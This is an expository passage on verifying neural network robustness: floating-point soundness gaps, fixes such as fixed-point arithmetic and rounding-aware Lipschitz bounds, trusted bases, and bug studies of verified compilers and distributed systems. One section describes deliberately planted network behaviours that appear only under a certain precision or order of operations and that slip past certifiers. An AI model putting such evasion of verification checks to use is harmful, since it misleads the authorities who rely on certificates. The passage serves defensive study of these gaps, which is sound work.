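Outward rounding also makes the bounds wider, and in a deep network the extra width builds up. Murray ran GPUPoly, the ERAN library's GPU version of DeepPoly, on five image networks. In double precision, it lost no certificates to rounding. In the mode meant for networks that run in single precision, it certified almost nothing on four of the five.

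### The implementation gap

Even with outward rounding, the certifier must model what the deployed network computes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a certifier analyses and the program that runs. Most certifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which lists the operations but does not fix the order of the additions inside them.

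Other software and hardware determine those details later. A graphics library may switch between convolution algorithms depending on the workload, and a framework may merge neighbouring layers to save time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as exponentials. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but the standard program for running ONNX files does not. This problem has already affected VNN-COMP, where some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another.

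In 2025, researchers from the group that had misled MIPVerify drew a distinction between theoretical and practical soundness. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the full-precision model's output for every input in the region, even though the certifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network might produce there. Let N be the full-precision model and B the set of outputs that the certifier's bounds allow. Let Nₑ be the function the network computes in one particular execution e, with its own order of operations and precision. The two requirements are then:

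- Theoretical soundness: N(x) ∈ B for every x in the region.
- Practical soundness: Nₑ(x) ∈ B for every x in the region and every execution e that the environment allows.

The researchers proved that interval bounds can be theoretically sound and still miss an output of the deployed network if the order of operations is unknown. For example, suppose the certifier evaluates the sum with 2^24 by subtracting first, as (2^24 − 2^24) + 1. Every step is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and the result is the interval [1, 1]. That interval is correct for the full-precision model, but a deployed network that computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in single precision outputs 0, which lies outside it. The certifier also misses this output if it uses the network's order but works in double precision.

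Trying every order of addition is impractical. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a neuron may have hundreds of inputs.

The researchers also tested certifiers on networks with planted behaviours that appear only under a certain order of operations or precision. These networks were 98.11% accurate in one environment and 0.11% accurate in another. Accidental rounding errors would not look like this, because even random guessing would score far higher than 0.11%. Every certifier configuration they tested missed at least two of the planted behaviours.

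### How far ordinary networks are affected

These networks were built to exploit rounding, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary network violates its certificate. Murray measured this with the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified in Dafny. Since that certifier calculates with exact fractions, any false certificate must come from the network's own rounding. The certifier's Lipschitz bounds are also loose, which might have been enough to offset such errors.

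Rounding error can make a certificate false. For each of the three networks from the original evaluation, Murray found 30 false certificates and then stopped searching. These were for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than any change a user would care about. But when the networks ran in half precision, which has only 11 significant bits, Murray found counterexamples at values of ε thousands of times larger, up to about 0.009.

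An attack on the certified test images found no counterexamples in single precision at the usual values of ε from the original evaluation, though it could have missed some. The result makes sense because a false certificate requires rounding errors larger than the slack in the certificate and the looseness of the Lipschitz bound combined. For these networks, the errors are tiny in comparison.

Murray then altered the networks so that large numbers cancel in the last layer. On MNIST, this made the rounding errors about a million times larger but did not change the Lipschitz bounds or greatly change the margins. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and the attack refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. Both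 images in each pair had ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting the certifier to real image files would not have prevented these refutations.

The danger therefore depends on who supplies the network. Developers who train their own networks and run them in single precision have little reason to worry about rounding at ordinary values of ε. An authority that approves networks from outside companies faces a greater risk, because the supplier chooses the weights and may also control how the network runs. Zombori and colleagues had this case in mind.

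An attacker who controls only the inputs can do less. Jia and Rinard refuted certificates for networks they had not tampered with, but only for images they had dimmed until MIPVerify could just barely certify them. Changes in the computing environment can also change the answer without any attacker, but in an ordinary network this should happen only when the margin is extremely small.

### Fixing the order and the precision

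One way to achieve practical soundness is to decide exactly how the network will run and analyse that execution. If the order and precision of the operations are known, an interval-based certifier can follow the same steps with outward rounding. This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the deployed network's values x̂ and ŷ lie in [l, u] and [l′, u′], their rounded sum lies between l + l′ rounded down and u + u′ rounded up. The same reasoning applies to multiplication and ReLU, so the bounds hold at every step.

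In the example, a certifier that adds in the same order and precision as the network gets [0, 2], which contains both the deployed network's output of 0 and the full-precision output of 1.

The argument doesn't apply directly to certifiers with linear bounds. Back-substitution rearranges sums, so it would simplify x + 2^24 − 2^24 to x. The network's rounded result may differ, so the certifier would need an extra allowance for rounding at every neuron.

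A certificate obtained this way applies only to one implementation. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of such certifiers state which implementations their results cover, since switching to a faster method such as Winograd's could invalidate the results. Users may have to give up speed to keep the guarantee. On parallel hardware that doesn't add in a fixed order, the certifier would have to cover every order that might occur.

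A more thorough version of this approach verifies the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extracts a network's implementation as plain C code and passes it to general software verifiers, which can model floating-point arithmetic exactly. The researchers tested these verifiers on an expanded version of NeuroCodeBench, their collection of verification problems, and concluded that the approach is possible in principle but that existing tools cannot yet handle problems this large. The tools would also need built-in support for mathematical libraries and special methods for neural network code.

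### Using whole numbers

Another solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every value as an integer times a fixed unit. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large for its format. With 8-bit weights and activations, each product is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a sum of 784 products stays below 13 million. That fits in a 32-bit integer, which can hold totals of more than two billion.

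Quantised networks are networks converted to low-precision numbers, usually 8-bit, although some use only three values or even two. The conversion has to preserve the network's accuracy, and a certificate for the original network does not automatically apply to the quantised one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that certifying quantised networks requires methods such as solvers for formulas about bits or whole numbers, which differ from the methods in α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

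Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get a similar effect on floating-point hardware. Suppose all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/64, for example, the exact sums are multiples of 1/4096, and rounding removes any error below 1/8192. The hardware can then add the products in any order without changing the final value.

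### A bound for every order of addition

Murray also developed a certifier that accounts for the network's rounding without fixing the order of additions. It extends the Lipschitz method that Tobler and colleagues verified in Dafny. A Lipschitz bound can't describe the deployed network directly, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are. The certifier therefore keeps the Lipschitz bound for the full-precision model and separately bounds how much the deployed network's output can differ from that model's.

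The bound from the start of this section makes this possible, because it holds for every order of addition. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision, it allows an error of about 6. The computed value must therefore lie between about −5 and 7, a range that includes both 0 and 1.

The certifier applies the bound one layer at a time. Let Dᵢ be the largest possible distance between the deployed and full-precision values after layer i. The input needs no rounding, so D₀ = 0, and for each hidden layer

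Dᵢ = αᵢDᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ.

The factor αᵢ is the most the layer can magnify an incoming error, and βᵢ is the new error it adds. The new error grows with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the incoming values. The bound doesn't apply if a value exceeds the largest number in the format, so the certifier also checks that none can.

From the last of these distances, it computes two limits on the error in the margin. E₀ applies to the original input x₀, and E applies to every input in the region. Let M be the margin that the deployed network produces at x₀ and L the Lipschitz bound. At any other input in the region, the deployed margin can be smaller than M for three reasons:

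- At x₀, the full-precision margin may be smaller than M by up to E₀.
- Moving to the other input can reduce the full-precision margin by up to ε·L.
- At the other input, the deployed margin may be smaller than the full-precision one by up to E.

The certifier therefore issues a certificate only if

M > ε·L + E₀ + E for every other class.

The check rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual ε on the altered networks.

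The table shows the percentage of inputs certified for six ordinary networks. HIGGS is a data set from particle physics, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. "Real numbers" is the result without allowance for the network's rounding.

| Data set | ε | Real numbers | Floating point | Floating point with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
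| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where more than half the certificates are lost. Rounding errors are proportional to the size of the inputs, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the small ε. The average allowance for rounding was larger than the average allowance for changes to the input. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

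The worst-case allowance is usually much larger than the actual error. Before deployment, a user can run the network on the same input in both single and double precision and measure the difference. Adding the largest possible error of the double-precision run, which is very small, gives a much tighter limit on the error for that input. The double-precision run also shows how large the values inside the network are, which tightens the limit for the rest of the region. The last column of the table comes from these measurements.

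The new certifier also computes the Lipschitz bounds for CIFAR-10 in minutes rather than hours, because it does most of the calculation in double precision and adds an allowance for rounding. At half precision, however, it certifies nothing because the error bounds become too large.

The guarantee covers only networks that have nothing but fully connected layers and whose activation functions involve no rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. The hardware must also round each operation to the nearest representable number and keep very small results. TensorFlow's single-precision code replaces such results with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a different program. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but it has been proved only on paper.

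Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. On the three networks from the Dafny evaluation, the part of this program that ignores the network's rounding gave exactly the same results as the Dafny certifier. The Rocq proof assumes that the network adds the terms of each sum one after another. For any other order, the guarantee relies on a textbook result that the Rocq proof does not cover.

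## What must still be trusted

Suppose a user learns that researchers have verified a certifier, and wants to conclude that a product containing a certified network is robust. The argument needs five premises:

1. The certifier's rules are sound.
2. The certifier's code follows those rules.
3. The solver, theorem prover or proof checker behind the guarantee gives correct answers.
4. The file that the certifier analysed describes the network that runs in the product.
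5. The property that the certifier proved is the one the user wants.

If the first three premises are true, the stated property holds for the network in the file. Premise 4 extends this result to the running program, and premise 5 connects it to what the user cares about. If any premise is false, the product may still be robust, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

### Which premises each method supports

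ProveSound supports the soundness of the rules for layers up to a chosen width, but it does not show that a library's code follows them. The written proofs about Neuton, the compiler for ConstraintFlow specifications, partly show this for the programs Neuton generates. Tests run the whole tool, so a false certificate can reveal an error in the rules, the code or the solver, but passing the tests is only weak evidence that all three are correct.

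Once a proof certificate has been checked, the answer it covers no longer depends on the first two premises, but it depends more on premise 3. The theorem about the Imandra checker supports premise 3, whereas the checker for the shared APTP format relies on Gurobi.

A single proof covers both the rules and the code of the Dafny certifier, because the proof is about the program that runs. Relying on that proof still requires trusting Dafny.

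The work on rounding supports premise 4 for arithmetic. But a developer might also certify one version of a network, then retrain it and ship the new weights. Comparing checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents, would reveal this. If the developer converts the network to another format for a phone, however, the checksums will differ even if the conversion is correct, so someone has to check the conversion itself.

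None of these methods supports premise 5.

### The trusted base of each method

The table compares what must be correct for a reported proof to hold for the full-precision model. The middle column covers Marabou answers that the Imandra checker has accepted.

| Part | ProveSound | Checked answers | Verified code (Dafny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver or prover | Z3 | Imandra | Dafny and Z3 |
| Handwritten mathematics | Proofs that the method covers all networks within its limits | None for the checker's theorem | Three standard facts used as axioms |
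| Definitions of network operations | Those in ProveSound | Marabou's equations and ReLU constraints | Those in the Dafny code |
| Other unverified code | ProveSound's Python code and the whole certifier | Marabou's translation of the network and property | Code that passes data to the verified methods |
| Reader of model files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler or interpreter | Python's, and the certifier's own | Imandra's | Dafny's, and that of the language it produces |
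| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An error in Z3 does the most harm if Z3 misses a counterexample, because ProveSound then accepts an unsound rule. If Z3 reports a false counterexample, a developer can discover this by putting the numbers into the rule. Desmartin and colleagues know of no SMT solver verified in a proof assistant. Some proof assistants instead check the evidence that a solver produces for each answer, much as a proof checker does for Marabou. ProveSound relies on Z3's answer alone. Dafny also uses Z3, so proofs in ProveSound and Dafny are not fully independent.

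ProveSound replaces a separate handwritten proof for each certifier with one set of handwritten proofs about the method. Singh and colleagues need to get these proofs right only once, but a mistake in them could affect every certifier that ProveSound accepts. Such mistakes are easy to miss, as with the apparent slip in their printed formula for checking loops.

The definitions of operations are short, so they are easier to inspect. They still need inspection, as the misprinted formula for HardSwish showed.

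For checked answers, reading the problem correctly matters more than reading the proof correctly. If a program misreads one of the multipliers in a certificate, the checker will either reject the proof or find that the altered multipliers also work, and neither outcome produces a false certificate. If the program misreads an equation or a bound, the checker may accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

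### Does the checker need a checker?

A sceptic can object that checking a certifier only moves the problem, because the checker then needs its own checker, and so on without end.

The usual argument is that verification can stop at a part that is much easier to get right than the original tool. A proof checker is far simpler than a mature certifier and doesn't need to change whenever the certifier's search strategy does. Desmartin and colleagues verified a checker, but they consider it close to infeasible to verify a mature certifier directly.

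A faulty checker does harm only when the certifier gives a false answer and the checker accepts its certificate. This should be rare if the two programs have unrelated faults, but it is more likely if they share a component, such as Gurobi, which both Marabou and the APTP checker use.

The reply depends on the trusted base being small, stable and widely examined, but a trusted base does not always have all three qualities. Z3 is large, but many unrelated projects use it, so its users have many chances to notice errors. ProveSound's Python code is more specialised and has had less time to attract scrutiny. Studies of other verified software provide some evidence on whether proofs confine errors to the parts they do not cover.

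### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler that translates a large part of the C language into machine instructions. Its developers have proved much of the translation correct in a proof assistant. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it along with ten other compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM.

Csmith writes random C programs that each calculate a number from their variables and print it. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This works only if the C standard allows just one result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose behaviour the standard leaves undefined. It also had to avoid depending on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler.

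The neural network competition also compares tools, but certifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with average pooling. In the compiler tests, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, though CompCert's errors were in different places from the other compilers' errors.

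Six of CompCert's errors were in the front end, an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. One affected the expression

−1 <= (1 && x).

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert produced a program that returned 0, probably because the compiler treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number no lower than −32,768, but CompCert generated one with −44,432. The description omitted this limit, so the proof could not rule out the error. The assembler, which handles the next step, rejected the number, so these bugs did not silently produce a wrong program. The researchers also found a few crashes.

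They found no errors in CompCert's middle stage, which rearranges programs to make them faster, although they found errors there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no further mistranslations in the development version of CompCert. CompCert's main developer had also extended the proof to cover some of the front-end conversions, partly in response to the bug reports.

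This is good evidence that the proof prevented errors, because Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle stage. But Csmith did not generate floating-point calculations, so the study did not test how reliably CompCert translates the arithmetic that neural networks mostly use.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and simulated faults such as duplicated network messages and interrupted writes to disk. They found 16 bugs:

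| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (code connecting the verified part to the operating system) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Distributed protocols (rules for coordinating the servers) | 0 |

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed while interpreting it.

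One bug in this group was in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use. A crash like this in a certifier would leave the user without an answer, but it would not produce a false certificate.

The bugs in the verification tools are more worrying. Two of them could make IronFleet's verification framework accept an incorrect program. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and a signal from the operating system triggered the other. IronFleet's developers wrote and verified it in Dafny, which is also the language of the verified neural network certifier. These bugs show that a verification framework can falsely report success, though they do not show that anything is wrong with that certifier.

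The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the three verified systems. Their review of known bugs in unverified distributed systems turned up many protocol bugs. The unverified code at the boundary was usually only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and they found no shim bugs in it.

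Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core verifier or the hardware, so their study leaves part of the table above untested. They reported no bugs in these components, but that is not evidence that Z3 or a processor is reliable.

In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects to the comparison with unverified systems. He argues that a fair comparison would give different techniques the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. Neither study does this, and the compiler results suggest that sustained testing can greatly reduce errors. In a trial with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of mistranslation fell from about 0.25% in version 2.6 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Its developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, so the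 rate on other programs may have fallen less.

Jones's objection leaves open whether verification is worth the effort, but it does not affect the evidence that nearly all the bugs in both studies were in parts the proofs did not cover. This evidence supports the reply to the sceptic, although small trusted parts still contained serious errors.

In a neural network certifier, the parts most like the shim layer are the code that reads model files and the code that turns a network and a property into a problem for the prover. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such boundaries, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found. A similar test for a certifier could load a model file, run the resulting network on many inputs and compare its outputs with those of the program used in the product. A large difference would show that the certifier had analysed the wrong network.

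### Proving the wrong property

The two specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show how a correct proof can fail to establish what its users expect. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this feature, the program still passed verification. The developers said they knew the specification omitted this requirement. In Chapar, an example program contained a check that repeated a condition the program had already tested, so the check could never fail.

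A property file for a neural network can contain a similar mistake. If someone swaps a pixel's lower and upper bounds, no input satisfies both, so the region is empty. Every statement about all the inputs in an empty region is true, so a sound certifier can correctly report that the network is robust there. Negative testing, as Fonseca and colleagues call it, can detect such mistakes by deliberately introducing an error and checking that verification fails. For a certifier, a user could replace the claimed label with a wrong one. If the certifier still reports a proof, either the region is empty or the certifier is unsound.

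The units can also be wrong, because many programs rescale an image before passing it to the network. If a program divides brightness values by 0.25, a change of 0.1 in the network's input corresponds to a change of 0.025 in the original image. A user who overlooks this will think the certificate covers changes four times as large as it does.

### What local robustness leaves out

Even a correctly written robustness property covers only a small part of what people usually mean by a reliable network, and a sound certifier does not change this.

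The first limit is that the certification rate on the MNIST test images may not hold for other images. If future images come from the same source, a standard statistical estimate is that the Dafny certifier would certify between about 95.3% and 96.1% of them. This estimate is not a proof, and it doesn't cover images from a different camera or group of writers. Because the certifier is fast once it has its Lipschitz bounds, a product could run it on each new image. The user would then know whether nearby images get the same label, but not whether the label is right.

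Certifiers often certify inputs that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, 1,017 of the Dafny certifier's 4,612 certificates (22%) were for misclassified images. These certificates were still true, because the network gave the same wrong answer throughout each region. In the extreme case, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input for every ε.

Changes outside the region can be just as harmless to a human reader as those inside it. Suppose an image shows the digit 1 as a white bar on a black background, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the bar one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels white and 20 black. If black is 0 and white is 1, the Euclidean distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3, which is 21 times the ε of 0.3 used for MNIST. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the shift, although a person would barely notice it. A certifier can instead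 prove robustness to shifts or rotations, as DeepPoly did for rotations, but the user has to think of each kind of change beforehand and describe it mathematically.

Choosing a larger ε does not solve this, because robustness over a large enough region is undesirable. If each pixel may change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, every image can turn into the same uniform grey. A network that is robust for all images at this ε must give them all the same label. At smaller values, the same conflict arises wherever the regions around two images of different classes overlap, since no network can give both correct labels to an input in the overlap.
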